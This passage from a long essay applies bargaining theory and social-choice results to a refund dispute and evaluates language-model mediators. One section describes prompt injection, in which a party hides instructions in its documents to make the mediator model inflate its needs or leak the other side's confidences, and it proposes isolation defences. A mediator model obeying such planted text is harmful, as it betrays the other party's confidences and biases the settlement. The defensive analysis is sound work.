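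- Nash: (u_b − d_b) × (u_s − d_s)
- Kalai–Smorodinsky: the lower of (u_b − d_b)/(m_b − d_b) and (u_s − d_s)/(m_s − d_s)
- Egalitarian: the lower of u_b − d_b and u_s − d_s

The Nash solution picks the plan with the largest product of the two parties' gains. Changing the plan raises this product if it increases one party's gain by a larger factor than it shrinks the other's. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution compares each party's gain with the most that party could have gained, and the egalitarian rule compares the two gains directly. Earlier examples applied the egalitarian rule to total scores, but bargaining theorists usually apply it to gains.

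At even odds the disagreement point is (42.5, 35.5), and five plans are better than court for both sides.

| Plan | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Product | Lower share of best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | 27.5 | 25.5 | 701 | 63% |
| P4 | 43.5 | 9.5 | 413 | 33% |
| P5 | 13 | 15 | 195 | 30% |
| P8 | 15 | 29 | 435 | 34% |
| P10 | 0.5 | 18.5 | 9 | 1% |

All three rules select P3. Going from P3 to P4 would multiply the buyer's gain by about 1.6 but divide the seller's by about 2.7, so the product of their gains would fall.

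The rules rest on different principles. John Nash showed in 1950 that only his rule satisfies the first four requirements below. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky later replaced the fourth with a version of the fifth.

| Requirement | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other outcome is better for both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parties in identical positions get the same | Yes | Yes | Yes |
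| Changing the units of one party's scores makes no difference | Yes | Yes | No |
| Removing outcomes that the rule didn't choose makes no difference | Yes | No | Yes |
| New outcomes that improve one party's options never leave that party worse off | No | Yes | Yes |

The third requirement matters because nobody knows whether a point means the same to the buyer and the seller. If each of the seller's points counted three times, every Nash product would triple, so P3 would still win. The egalitarian rule would switch to P4, because the smaller of the two parties' gains would be 28.5 under P4 and 27.5 under P3. Because it meets the fourth requirement, the Nash solution avoids the problem that bad plans on the list cause for rankings.

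Adding up the two parties' scores instead would leave P3 and P4 tied at 131. They differ only in whether the seller's review comes down, which raises the buyer's score by 16 points and lowers the seller's by 16. The result would also depend on the units. Doubling the seller's scores would make P11 the winner, and P11 gives everything to the seller. Giving both parties 100 points to divide is one way to fix the units, but *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which concerns cooperation between agents who can't communicate, argues against relying on such normalised sums. It suggests that the Nash solution may be a good Schelling point, an outcome that each side would expect the other to choose.

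Nash's proof covers negotiations in which the parties can also agree on lotteries over outcomes. Kıbrıs and Sertel object that most real negotiations aren't like this. Lotteries wouldn't change the Nash choice at even odds, but both parties would do better on average with a certain lottery than with P8. A 60 per cent chance of P3 and a 40 per cent chance of P7 would give the buyer an average of 58.6 points and the seller 68.8.

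### When the buyer has the better case

The law affects these rules through the disagreement point. Suppose the buyer has a photograph of the jersey in its packaging, which raises the buyer's chance of winning to 80 per cent. The expected verdict is now (59.6, 23.8), so the buyer would do better in court than under P8, which gives the buyer 57.5.

| Plan | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Product | Lower share of best possible gain |
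|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 24.4 | 7.2 | 176 | 19% |
| P3 | 10.4 | 37.2 | 387 | 39% |
| P4 | 26.4 | 21.2 | 560 | 57% |
| P6 | 11.9 | 10.7 | 127 | 29% |

All three rules now choose P4. The buyer gets the seller's review taken down as well as the refund, and the extra 16 points come from the seller. But the Nash rule chooses P3 whenever the buyer's chance of winning is between about 16 and 69 per cent, so the parties need a precise forecast only near those limits.

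The unanimity compromise and the veto core still give P3 and P8, because the odds don't affect how either party ranks the twelve plans. A mediator who used them could recommend P8, which the buyer should refuse. Kıbrıs and Sertel recognise this weakness and offer a variant, the rational compromise, which first deletes every plan that is worse than no deal for either party. Fallback bargaining on the remaining plans gives P3 at even odds and P4 at 80 per cent. A method based on rankings can therefore take the law into account, as long as each party also ranks going to court alongside the plans.

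Using the expected verdict as the disagreement point assumes that bargaining ends when the judge rules. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) considers people who take one contested item, such as a vase, to court and then negotiate over everything else. It argues that a good bargaining rule should give nobody a reason to take one item to court first.

The Nash solution fails that test in the jersey dispute. Suppose a court is equally likely to rule for either party on the refund, and the parties then apply the Nash solution to the reviews and apologies. They choose P4 if the buyer wins and P12 if the seller wins. The average is (57.5, 64.5), which is 3.5 points better for the seller than P3 and 12.5 points worse for the buyer. Court fees could easily cancel the seller's gain, but in a larger case the incentive might be enough to delay a settlement.

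### Should a fair plan follow the odds in court?

A practical reason for following the odds is that a party with a strong case can refuse a plan that ignores it. There is also a moral reason. If the photograph shows that the seller probably sent the wrong jersey, the buyer has a better claim to the money than before, and it would be odd for a fair procedure to ignore that. A rule that offered every claimant the same compromise would also encourage people to bring bad claims.

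But a party's chance of winning can differ from its chance of being right. An honest buyer who threw away the packaging has weaker evidence than one who kept it, and an experienced seller may know better how to present a case. A plan based on the expected verdict reflects these advantages.

The disagreement point also includes harm that the court would leave in place. If the buyer's claim for a refund is hopeless, the disagreement point is (14, 55), and the Nash solution is P7, a half refund in exchange for taking down the buyer's review. The buyer gets half the money despite having no legal claim to it, because the seller badly wants the review gone. This looks like payment for silence if the review is honest, and like extortion if it is false. So before calculating anything, a mediator should ask whether each side has a right to keep doing what it threatens to keep doing.

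People also disagree about their odds of winning in court. Both sides would prefer P3 to court even when both are overconfident. If each believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, P3 is the only one of the twelve plans that both would accept. This is a better argument for P3 than any single product.

The parties may agree on the odds and still disagree about what is fair. At 80 per cent, the buyer might consider P4 fair, while the seller thinks the law should not matter and considers P3 fair. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls an agent exploitable if it accepts less than it would get under the outcome it considers fair, while the other side gets more than it would under that same outcome. By this standard, the buyer should turn down P3, which gives the buyer 16 points less than P4 and the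 seller 16 more, and the seller should likewise turn down P4. They would then go to court, although both would do better under either plan. Parties are less likely to reach this deadlock if they choose a rule before seeing any scores, because neither knows yet which rule will favour it.

### Adjusted winner and Smartsettle

In the 1990s, before he and Kilgour studied fallback bargaining, Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor developed the adjusted winner procedure for two-party disputes. It also starts with each side dividing 100 points among the issues. Each issue first goes to the side that put more points on it. The side with more points in total then hands issues over, starting with those the two sides value most similarly, until the two totals are equal, which requires splitting at most one issue.

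In the jersey dispute, the buyer wins the refund (57 points against 39), and the seller gets the buyer's review taken down (30 against 14). They tie on the seller's review, so suppose the seller gets to keep it up. Neither side has to lose on the apologies, so both receive one. This gives P3, which is worth 70 points to the buyer and 61 to the seller. To close the gap, the buyer gives up about 9 per cent of the refund, which leaves each side with about 64.7 points.

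This plan wasn't on the list of twelve, because the experimenters allowed only full, half or no refunds. Adjusted winner can therefore create new options, but only by dividing an issue that somebody has already named, so it can't add store credit. It also doesn't account for the alternative of going to court. If the buyer had a 90 per cent chance of winning, a trial would be worth 65.3 points to the buyer, who would do slightly better by refusing the equal split.

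Commercial software has taken a narrower approach. Law360's *Settlement of legal dispute using B.C.-produced robot mediator called first ever* describes Smartsettle ONE, a system designed by Ernest Thiessen and his company, iCan Systems, and inspired by Nash's work on utility. It helps two parties agree on a single number, such as the size of a payment. Each party moves markers along a slider to set an offer that the other side can see and a secret bid showing what it would accept. The software uses the offers and bids to look for a settlement, so neither party has to reveal its limit to the other. But because the parties negotiate only one number, they can't trade other terms, such as reviews or apologies.

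### Searching for drafts with Mediator.ai

Choosing the best of twelve plans by their Nash products takes a few minutes with a calculator, but real disputes don't come with a complete list of plans. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, point out that classical methods require the whole range of efficient outcomes, which real datasets don't contain. Generative models that learn from human negotiations often copy people's mistakes and produce deals that are far from efficient.

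Mediator.ai, a website that opened in April 2026, searches for an agreement instead. *Show HN*, a launch post by the pseudonymous developer sanity, traces the idea to a prenuptial agreement eight years earlier. The couple's mediator was helpful but had no systematic way of reaching a final text. Nash's solution looked like the answer, but it needs a utility function for each person, which even experts struggle to write for a complicated agreement. The developer later found that language models are poor at estimating utilities directly but good at predicting which of two drafts a person would prefer.

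On the site, a language model interviews each party separately. The system uses the models' comparisons to estimate how much each party would value a draft. A genetic algorithm then searches for an agreement that both are likely to accept by repeatedly scoring a collection of candidates and combining and altering the best ones. In generative social choice terms, the comparisons answer discriminative queries and the search answers a generative one.

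Comparisons alone, however, only rank the plans and don't show how far apart they are. A common way to estimate the distances is to count how often each draft wins, but that measures the model's confidence rather than the strength of the person's preference. A model could assign a near-certain probability to the seller preferring one wording of an apology to another, even if the seller barely cares. Asking about lotteries would be more informative. If the seller is indifferent between P8 for certain and an even chance of P3 or P7, then by the standard definition of utility, P8's utility is halfway between theirs. The comparisons must also include the outcome of no agreement, since the Nash product depends on each party's gain over that outcome.

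Everything the system does after the interview depends on the model's predictions, and sanity's post includes no results from real disputes. Searching through thousands of drafts also worsens the overrating problem described earlier.

The site's example is a fictional bakery whose owners, Maya and Daniel, agreed to share it equally. Maya now wants 70 per cent, and the draft gives her 60. Several readers of the launch post complained that this just splits the difference between a fair agreement and a new demand. Another replied that the 60–40 split mattered less than a term that lets Daniel return to an equal share if he commits to the business again. Under the Nash solution, Maya's share should depend on how each partner would fare if the bakery broke up and how much each cares about the various terms, not on opening demands. If the result is the midpoint, the system needs to explain why,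 or the loser will assume that asking for more would have got them a better deal.

### The party that can afford to wait

A more serious complaint in the same discussion was that the Nash solution doesn't account for power. If one side can veto any deal and hardly cares about something the other needs desperately, the result won't be fair in the ordinary sense.

Fiss's objection to settlement applies to the Nash solution. In the earlier example, a claimant with an expected verdict of 60 would keep only 40 after paying for a trial. Suppose she is an injured worker suing a company whose lawyers are on salary, so the company expects a trial to cost it only the 60. If both sides value money in proportion to the amount, the Nash solution is 50, halfway between 40 and 60. If their legal costs were equal, it would be 60.

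Urgent need lowers the payment further. Suppose two people are dividing $100 and both get nothing if they fail to agree. One is rich and values every dollar equally. The other is so short of money that the first $25 would help as much as the next $75, as when utility is the square root of the amount. If x is the poorer person's share, the Nash product, √x × (100 − x), is highest when that person receives $33. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them $38. Echenique and Núñez's share-based compromise gives them $50, because it uses only each person's order of preference, and both prefer more money to less.

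One reply to the complaint was that the Nash solution reflects an inequality that already exists. An armed robber can take what he likes from an unarmed person unless the state stops him, and leaving this out of the formula won't protect anyone. The reply is right about what people will accept. If the company would have to pay only 60 in court, it won't agree to pay 70, whatever a mediator considers fair.

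But the reply shows only that a plan has to be at least as good as court for both sides. It doesn't follow that the gains beyond that point should depend on their bargaining power. A mediator could use the disagreement point only to remove unacceptable plans, then choose among the rest by another standard. With the buyer at 80 per cent, P1, P3, P4 and P6 are acceptable to both. Of these, P3 gives the highest score to whichever side scores lower, and it still gives the buyer 10.4 points more than court. In the worker's case, any payment between 40 and 60 is acceptable, and a mediator who thinks that wealth shouldn't affect the outcome could propose 59. Proposing 59 keeps the influence of legal strength and removes most of the influence of legal costs.

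The company might still hold out for less, and the worker might have to give in. The reader who raised the complaint suggested that mediators need some power, such as the power to make the stronger party take part and to reject exploitative proposals. A private website can't do either. A court that referred cases to such a system could require the company to attend, or could pay for the worker's lawyer so that the worker could afford to refuse a bad offer.

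Better software alone won't remove the inequality. In *Game Over*, Eidenmüller (2024) expects AI to make information easy to get and haggling unnecessary, so that quick agreements in the middle of a bargaining range both sides can see could become normal. He also expects sophisticated negotiators to respond by shifting that range. If the company gets the system to estimate the expected verdict at 40 instead of 60, the worker can expect only 20 from court after costs, and the Nash solution drops from 50 to 30.

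## How parties and designers can tilt the result

The scores for the twelve jersey plans depend on how the buyer and the seller each divided 100 points among four goals. The calculations so far assumed that both divided their points honestly, but the seller has a reason not to.

### A profitable lie

At even odds, if both parties report their points honestly, the Nash solution is P3, a full refund with only the buyer's review withdrawn. The seller's true weights are 39 for the refund, 30 for removing the buyer's review, 16 for keeping the seller's own review and 15 for an apology. Suppose the seller instead reports 70, 10, 10 and 10.

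| Outcome | Buyer | Seller, true | Seller, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court at even odds | 42.5 | 35.5 | 45 |
| P3: full refund, only the buyer's review withdrawn | 70 | 61 | 30 |
| P5: half refund, both reviews kept | 55.5 | 50.5 | 55 |
| P8: half refund, both reviews withdrawn | 57.5 | 64.5 | 55 |

On the reported figures, the seller would do better in court than under P3, so the mediator has to rule out P3. P8 now has the largest product of gains, at 15 × 10 = 150, ahead of P5 at 130. By the true weights, the lie raises the seller's score from 61 to 64.5 and lowers the buyer's from 70 to 57.5, so their total falls from 131 to 122.

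A much smaller lie would be enough. P8 wins if the seller moves just 11 points from the buyer's review to the refund. A model could misjudge the seller by that much accidentally, but its error might favour either side, whereas a party who lies can choose which side benefits.

Lying is risky, though, because the seller's best report depends on the odds in court and on what the buyer reports. If the buyer has an 80 per cent chance of winning, honest reports lead to P4, which is worth 45 to the seller. The same false report leads to P6, which is worth 34.5 to the seller and leaves the buyer 14.5 points worse off than P4. At even odds, if the buyer also claims to put 70 points on the refund and 10 on everything else, P5 and P8 tie, and P5 leaves both parties worse off than P3.

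Parties can also manipulate the result by misreporting their rankings. If both parties rank the plans honestly, the unanimity compromise selects P3 and P8. If the seller swaps P3 with P10, the next plan down in the seller's ranking, only P8 is selected. The buyer can get P3 alone by swapping P8 with P5. If both of them do this, the result is P3 and P8 again.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

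No better rule can remove the problem entirely. If a voting system doesn't use chance, at least three options can win, and voters may rank them in any order, then a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting her ranking (strategic voting). The only exception is a system with a dictator, a voter who always gets her favourite of the options that can win. Gibbard (1973) proved this in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently.

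Gibbard derived this from a broader theorem about game forms. A game form specifies the moves open to each player and the outcome of every combination of moves, but not the players' preferences. A dominant strategy is a move that is best for a player whatever the others do. Only a trivial game form can guarantee every player a dominant strategy whatever their preferences are. The theorem therefore also applies to procedures that ask people for points instead of rankings, or that use a chatbot to interview them.

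Adding chance helps little. If a lottery rule always rewards honesty and never picks a plan when another is better for everyone, it must choose a party at random and adopt that party's favourite plan. For the buyer and seller, this is a coin toss between P2 and P11. Both would do better under P3 than they would on average from the coin toss.

The theorem doesn't imply that lying helps in every dispute, or that the parties can work out which lie to tell. It also doesn't cover a choice between only two outcomes. When a party must either accept a mediator's proposal or go to court, the dominant strategy is to accept whenever the plan is better for them than court. One party's answer matters only if the other accepts, so a false answer gains nothing. This holds only if the proposal is final. If a refusal might bring a better offer, there are more than two outcomes and bluffing can help, which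 is another reason to save the proposal for the end.

Some disputes also limit what people can plausibly want. Suppose two parents are choosing what time their child changes homes on Sundays, and each has an ideal time and prefers times closer to it. The mediator announces a default of 5 p.m., then asks both parents for their ideals and picks the middle of the three times. If the parents want 6 and 7, the result is 6. The parent who wants 7 can't make it later by asking for 9, because 6 is still in the middle. If the mediator averaged the two ideals instead, the same exaggeration would move the result from 6:30 to 7:30. The drawback of picking the middle time is that the default wins whenever it falls between the two ideals, as it usually would in a fight over money.

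### When a worthwhile settlement fails

Even a procedure that copes with lying may miss deals that would benefit both sides. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies a seller with one indivisible object and one possible buyer. A cash settlement is similar, because the claimant in effect sells her claim to the defendant. The least she would accept and the most the defendant would pay are both private.

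Their theorem assumes that each side knows its own limit and regards the other's as a random number, independent of its own, that could fall anywhere in a known range. The two ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile. Neither side minds risk, each can refuse to take part if it expects to lose, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no procedure can produce a deal in all the cases where the buyer's limit is above the seller's and in no others.

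The result covers any number of rounds of offers because of the revelation principle. For any bargaining procedure, a coordinator could ask each side for its true limit and then play the strategy that side would have used. Neither side could gain by lying to the coordinator, because it could then also have gained by playing differently in the original procedure, where it was already using its best strategy. So it is enough to show that no procedure based on honest reports would work.

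Suppose the least the claimant will accept and the most the defendant will pay are each equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100,000. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best possible procedure produces a settlement only when the defendant's maximum exceeds the claimant's minimum by at least $25,000. A simple game analysed by Chatterjee and Samuelson achieves this. Each side names a figure, and if the defendant's is higher, they settle at the midpoint. In equilibrium, the claimant asks for two-thirds of her minimum plus $25,000, and the defendant offers two-thirds of his maximum plus about $8,300. If her minimum is $50,000 and his maximum is $60,000, she asks for about $58,300, he offers about $48,300, and they go to court. If his maximum is $80,000, they settle for $60,000. About 44 per cent of worthwhile settlements fail, but these are the ones with the least to gain, so the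 parties lose only about 16 per cent of the possible benefit.

A court could use a subsidy to ensure that neither side gets a better price by lying. It would give the claimant the figure that the defendant names, charge the defendant only the figure that the claimant names, and pay the difference. If the claimant would accept as little as $50,000 and the defendant would pay as much as $80,000, the claimant would receive $80,000, the defendant would pay $50,000, and the court would add $30,000. But the subsidy would average about $16,700 per dispute, as much as the parties gain from settling, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy would be enough. The parties could also collude by naming absurd figures and sharing the court's money.

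The theorem restricts mediators less than it may seem to. If a trial is so expensive that the claimant's minimum is always below $40,000 and the defendant's maximum is always above $50,000, a fixed price of $45,000 is always acceptable to both. The proof also doesn't cover cases where the two sides' limits rise and fall together, as they often will in a lawsuit because both sides are trying to predict the same verdict.

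Disputes over several things can be easier or harder to settle than disputes over one. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) analyses two parties, two different assets and payments in money. Suppose two patents are worth much more together than apart. Fully efficient trade is possible if two former business partners own one each, but impossible if one of them owns both. The pattern reverses for assets that partly replace each other. These results don't settle the jersey case, because reviews and apologies aren't assets that one side can hand to the other. They do show that the impossibility for a single object needn't carry over to a package.

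### Procedures for people who bargain strategically

Brams and Mitts (2014), in *Law and Mechanism Design*, want courts to require structured procedures in pretrial settlement talks, because the public also pays when bluffing leads to a trial. They review two procedures that make honesty a dominant strategy, and also describe Fair Buy-Sell, a commercial procedure for co-owners who want to separate. Each owner names a price for a half share, and whoever names the higher price buys the other out at the average of the two.

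Suppose Maya and Daniel, the bakery owners in Mediator.ai's example, use this procedure. Maya names $60,000 and Daniel names $40,000, so Maya buys Daniel's half at the midpoint, $50,000, and each comes out $10,000 ahead of the price they named. Brams and Mitts cite a proof that equal owners have an incentive to be truthful. Naming an honest price is safe, because nobody has to pay more or accept less than the price they name. But if Maya knew Daniel's figure, she could name $41,000 and pay only $40,500.

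Other procedures don't ask anyone to state a preference. In the shortlisting rules that Barberà and Coelho study, one side draws up a shortlist and the other picks from it. A fixed length would favour one of the roles, so in one version the parties also settle the length and the roles themselves. With the twelve jersey plans, it works like this:

1. The buyer chooses how many plans the shortlist will contain.
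2. The seller decides which of them will write the shortlist and which will pick.
3. One side writes the shortlist.
4. The other side picks a plan from it.

The buyer should choose a shortlist length of seven, according to Barberà and Coelho's formula. The seller then writes a shortlist of P8 and the six plans the buyer likes even less (P5, P7, P9, P10, P11 and P12), and the buyer picks P8. If the seller chooses the length and the buyer chooses the roles, the result is P3. Whoever moves second gets the plan it prefers from the unanimity compromise, so a mediator could toss a coin to decide the order. In another version, both sides submit shortlists at the same time, and the side with the shorter list picks a plan from the longer one. This gives each side a reason to offer more choices.

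The mediator doesn't need to know what anyone wants, but the parties have to know each other's rankings. Suppose the seller wrongly thinks the buyer prefers P5 to P8, which are only two points apart. The seller's best shortlist now seems to be one with P3 at the top, and the buyer picks P3. Full knowledge is a fair assumption for law firms choosing among well-known arbitrators, the main case Barberà and Coelho have in mind, but much less realistic for two strangers arguing about a jersey. The mediator could use a model to tell each side what the other wants, but only by revealing what they said in private.

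In the multimatum, a procedure by Echenique and Núñez, the parties also exchange sets of options. One party offers a set. The other either picks an option from it, which ends the procedure, or replies with a set at least as large. The first party must then pick an option from the reply.

Suppose only the refund is in dispute, and it can be any percentage. If the seller offers refunds from 0 to 30 per cent, the buyer can reply with 70 to 100, and the lowest refund the seller can then choose is 70. If the seller offers 0 to 50, the buyer can't gain by replying, because a reply of the same size would have to include a refund of 50 per cent or less. The seller therefore offers 0 to 50, and the buyer takes 50. Echenique and Núñez prove that every equilibrium of the multimatum gives their share-based compromise, and that every such compromise can result from an equilibrium.

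The proof requires a continuous range of outcomes, so it doesn't cover a list of twelve plans. The parties must again know each other's preferences. They must also commit in advance to accepting the result, because nothing in the procedure stops someone who dislikes it from going to court.

Whoever decides how to measure the size of a set has a great deal of power over the compromise. Echenique and Núñez prove that any efficient outcome can become the compromise under a suitable measure, as long as it is neither party's favourite. For example, if refunds between 0 and 20 per cent count for half the total size, the compromise is a 20 per cent refund.

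A designer might instead try to settle as many cases as possible, but this can weaken deterrence. Balzer and Schneider (2021), in *Managing a conflict*, look for the procedure with the highest rate of early settlement when parties can still go to court and need a reason to share what they know. They show that mediation protocols already in use can achieve this rate. But Klement and Neeman (2005), in *Against Compromise*, find an upper limit on how many cases can settle without weakening deterrence, in a model where the defendant knows whether she is liable and the plaintiff doesn't. The limit doesn't depend on litigation costs. If liable defendants could always settle as cheaply as those who aren't, they would have less reason to behave well. A designer who judges a mediation system only by its settlement rate may therefore help people who know they did wrong.

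### Control of the menu

Whoever controls which plans the parties see can tilt the result, even if the parties are honest and the rule is good. Suppose the model drafts only plans that include some refund, perhaps because its instructions treat refunds as ordinary customer service. This removes P9 to P12, and each party can block any of the remaining eight plans if it prefers at least five of the others. The buyer blocks P5, P7 and P8, and the seller blocks P1, P2 and P6, which leaves P3 and P4.

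| Plans the model leaves out | Veto core | Nash solution at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | P3 and P8 | P3 |
| All plans without a refund | P3 and P4 | P3 |
| All plans that withdraw only the buyer's review | P8 | P8 |

Replacing P8 with P4 in the core raises the buyer's score by 28.5 points and lowers the seller's by 19.5. The Nash solution doesn't change, but it would if its winning plan were left out. A designer might think it unfair to withdraw only one side's review and tell the model not to suggest doing so. This removes P3, and the result is then P8 under both rules.

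Even a partial bias can change the result. When the veto core weights plans by how often the model writes them, P8 drops out if the model writes each plan without a refund less than half as often as each plan with one. The seller would see that the final plan included a refund, but couldn't tell from it how often the model had written plans without one.

The choice of model and prompt is therefore part of the dispute. A marketplace that handles thousands of complaints could try many prompts and keep the one that produces the smallest refunds, while each buyer would see only one result. Blair and Larson point out in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* that open-ended text can reduce the organisers' power, because participants no longer have to choose from a preset list. But they warn that asking a model for a fair text can give it control of the agenda,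 and that nobody can see how it interprets fairness, which trade-offs it makes or which parts of people's opinions it emphasises. They apply this criticism to the Habermas Machine and to Fish and colleagues' method.

Applying a fairness rule to each token makes the choice among possible continuations explicit, but language models still influence the result. A base model proposes the candidate tokens, and other prompted models represent the participants. If the base model never proposes "no refund", the fairness rule can't select it.

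A neutral body, or the two parties together, should choose the model and prompt before anyone knows the details of the dispute. The mediator should publish the prompt and keep every draft so that either side can check them. Running the same prompt on past disputes would show whether it tends to favour businesses or customers. Each side could also choose one model to write half of the drafts.

The most direct remedy is to let the parties add plans of their own. The seller could write P12, which has no refund and takes down both reviews. But parties can also add decoys. The decoy from the previous section, a slightly worse version of P8, would help the seller by removing P3 from the unanimity compromise, so the procedure leads to P8 even when the buyer moves second. This would happen even though Coelho and Barberà describe their single-winner procedures as robust to the strategic inclusion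 of candidates. Giving each side the same small number of additions would limit the use of decoys. Such decoys don't affect the Nash solution.

### Influence through text

When a model infers preferences from what people write, the quality of the writing can change the scores. A buyer with a lawyer might explain at length why the refund matters, while the seller sends two irritable sentences. Under the egalitarian rule, a party who convinces the model that most plans would be unbearable gets a better plan. The Nash solution is less vulnerable because it isn't affected by exaggeration that applies to everything equally. But exaggerating the importance of the refund alone can still change the result, as the false points did in the first example.

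Bhattacharyya and colleagues' experiment suggests that this is a real concern, since drafts could score better with a model without being much better. However, the experiment didn't involve parties trying to manipulate a settlement plan. A mediator can reduce the advantage of skilful writing by asking both sides the same questions, with the same word limit, and by letting each correct the model's summary of its priorities. The mediator should also run the model twice, with the parties' statements in opposite orders, to check whether the order affects the plan.

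Submissions may also contain instructions meant for the model. A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the parties' documents as text, so it may treat a sentence in a document as a command. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection. A party could tell the model to exaggerate that party's needs, avoid certain plans or reveal what the other side said in confidence, and could place the instruction where a human reader would probably miss it.

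Telling the model to ignore instructions hidden in a party's documents is a weak defence, because the model may not follow the warning. It is safer to limit what each part of the system can do. One copy of the model could read only the seller's documents and return only the seller's weights, in a fixed format, and another could do the same for the buyer. A hidden instruction in the seller's documents could then distort the seller's weights, which the seller could have misreported anyway, but it couldn't change the buyer's weights or reveal the buyer's secrets. The copy that drafts plans would see the weights and a human-approved list of issues, not the original documents.

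This separation loses some of what makes free text useful, because weights leave out reasons and unexpected details. A human mediator can recover some of them by reading the documents and adding issues to the list by hand. She should read a version that shows all of the text the model receives, including anything the formatting hides. She can also rerun the system several times, leaving out a different document each time, and look closely at any document whose removal changes the plan more than its contents seem to justify.

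Parties increasingly use their own AI advisers. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, attorneys complain that this makes cases harder to resolve. They say AI gives clients unrealistic expectations, brings in inaccurate or irrelevant case law and makes clients doubt their lawyers more often. These are complaints rather than measurements of settlement rates, and the lawyers may be biased because AI competes with them.

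Unrealistic expectations could prevent a deal. Suppose a claim is worth 100 and a trial would cost each side 10. The defendant gives the claimant a 50 per cent chance of winning, so he would pay up to 60. If the claimant thinks her chance is 60 per cent, she will accept 50 or more, and they can settle. If a chatbot's advice raises her estimate to 80 per cent, she will want at least 70, which is more than the defendant will pay. A mediator could have a neutral lawyer estimate the odds for both sides and check every case that an adviser cites.

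AI advisers may also make profitable lies easier to find. The theorems show that opportunities to manipulate exist, but most people would struggle to discover that moving 11 points from a review to a refund changes the outcome. A program could test thousands of false reports using a guess at the buyer's weights. If the mediator uses a publicly available model, an adviser could test different statements on the same model and submit the one that works best.

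Keeping each side's weights confidential is a partial defence, because the seller can only guess at the buyer's weights, and a lie that works against one set can backfire against another. The right to refuse a plan protects the buyer only from plans worse than court. P8 is 15 points better than court for the buyer, who would probably accept it without knowing that honest reports would have led to P3.

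## Experiments with language models as mediators

The seller's lie about the refund works because the terms of the deal are still open. In 1985, Howard Raiffa, a pioneer of negotiation analysis, proposed a procedure that makes honesty less risky, which he called a post-settlement settlement. The parties first reach the best deal they can on their own. A neutral third party then talks to each privately and proposes a revised deal, which replaces the original only if both accept it.

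### Improving a deal that already exists

*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tests a language model as the neutral party in negotiations. In its example, a buyer urgently needs a web domain for a product launch. She hides her deadline while they negotiate the price, because the seller could use it to demand more. Once they have agreed on a price, she can safely mention her deadline, and the seller may admit that he wants a quick sale too.

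In the jersey dispute, suppose the buyer and seller have agreed on P5, a half refund with both reviews left up, which gives the buyer 55.5 points and the seller 50.5. This deal replaces the expected verdict as the disagreement point. Only P3 and P8 are better for both, and the Nash solution is P3. The first deal limits how much the buyer can lose if the seller lies, but the seller still has a reason to lie. If the seller moves seven points from the buyer's review to the refund, P3 no longer looks like an improvement for the seller, and the result is P8. The seller ends up with 64.5 points instead of 61, and the buyer with 57.5 instead of 70.

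Earlier software for improving finished deals had little success. Yang and Nyarko describe a 1997 study in which 14 pairs with an improvable deal reached the improvement stage, but only three improved their deal. In a 2016 study, 21 of 163 such pairs did. The programs relied on preferences that users had stated before negotiating, and some found that theirs had since changed. Users also had to reopen talks with the other side, which some disliked.

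After two people reach a deal, a language model can ask them about their preferences and write a new version of it. In January 2026, Yang and Nyarko recruited 344 people online to negotiate the sale of a domain by text chat, playing either a geography teacher who had bought it by mistake or a small business owner who wanted it. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person privately for three minutes. It could read the chat and the deal, but not the confidential instructions for each role unless someone pasted them in. A second prompt combined the two interviews into one proposal.

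Of the 75 pairs who received a proposal, 65 (87 per cent) accepted it. In nine of the other ten pairs, only one person rejected it. The 319 participants who reached a deal and answered the final survey rated five statements from 1 to 7.

| Statement | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the final agreement | 5.64 | 4.90 |
| The agreement feels fair to both sides | 5.55 | 4.84 |
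| I am satisfied with the process | 5.84 | 5.20 |
| I think the other side is satisfied | 5.99 | 5.64 |
| The agreement is clear and easy to implement | 6.21 | 6.17 |

The difference of 0.74 points in satisfaction has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.38 to 1.11. The other differences are also statistically significant, except the one in clarity.

The proposals kept the original price in 73 of the 75 pairs. They mostly added practical terms about when the buyer would pay, who would transfer the domain and who would cover the fees. Only 12 of the original deals had contained any term besides the price. The model therefore did well at filling in missing terms, which is useful for settlements too, but the experiment offers less evidence that it can find trades between things the parties value differently.

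Yang and Nyarko take the high acceptance rate as a sign that the proposals left at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The evidence is indirect because the experiment did not score the deals. Participants were promised a bonus based on the whole agreement, "including price and other terms", so they may have seen a longer agreement as a safer way to earn it. They were also told in advance that the AI would look for "win-win improvements". Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that this framing, or the extra attention, could explain part of the rise in satisfaction, since the comparison group had no interview.

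The interviews produced many ideas that people did not want. Public recognition or promotion, such as publicity for the other side, came up in 109 of 152 interviews, more than any other topic. Of the 105 people whose views on it could be coded, only 29 wanted it. The interviewer could suggest its own terms, so a mediator shouldn't treat how often a topic comes up as a measure of its importance.

In generative social choice terms, the experiment tested a private interview, a generative query and a final yes or no from each side. The model wrote only one proposal, so there was no rule for choosing among several, and nobody checked its predictions of what people would prefer. Yang and Nyarko know of no earlier published study in which a confidential model proposed a binding replacement to two real people.

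The negotiation was also a sale rather than a dispute, and neither side accused the other of anything. Anyone who rejected the proposal kept a deal they had already accepted, whereas people in a lawsuit usually have no such deal to fall back on. The closest legal use would come just after the parties settle on a sum of money, when a model could suggest a payment schedule, an apology or a change to a review.

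### A live mediator in the jersey dispute

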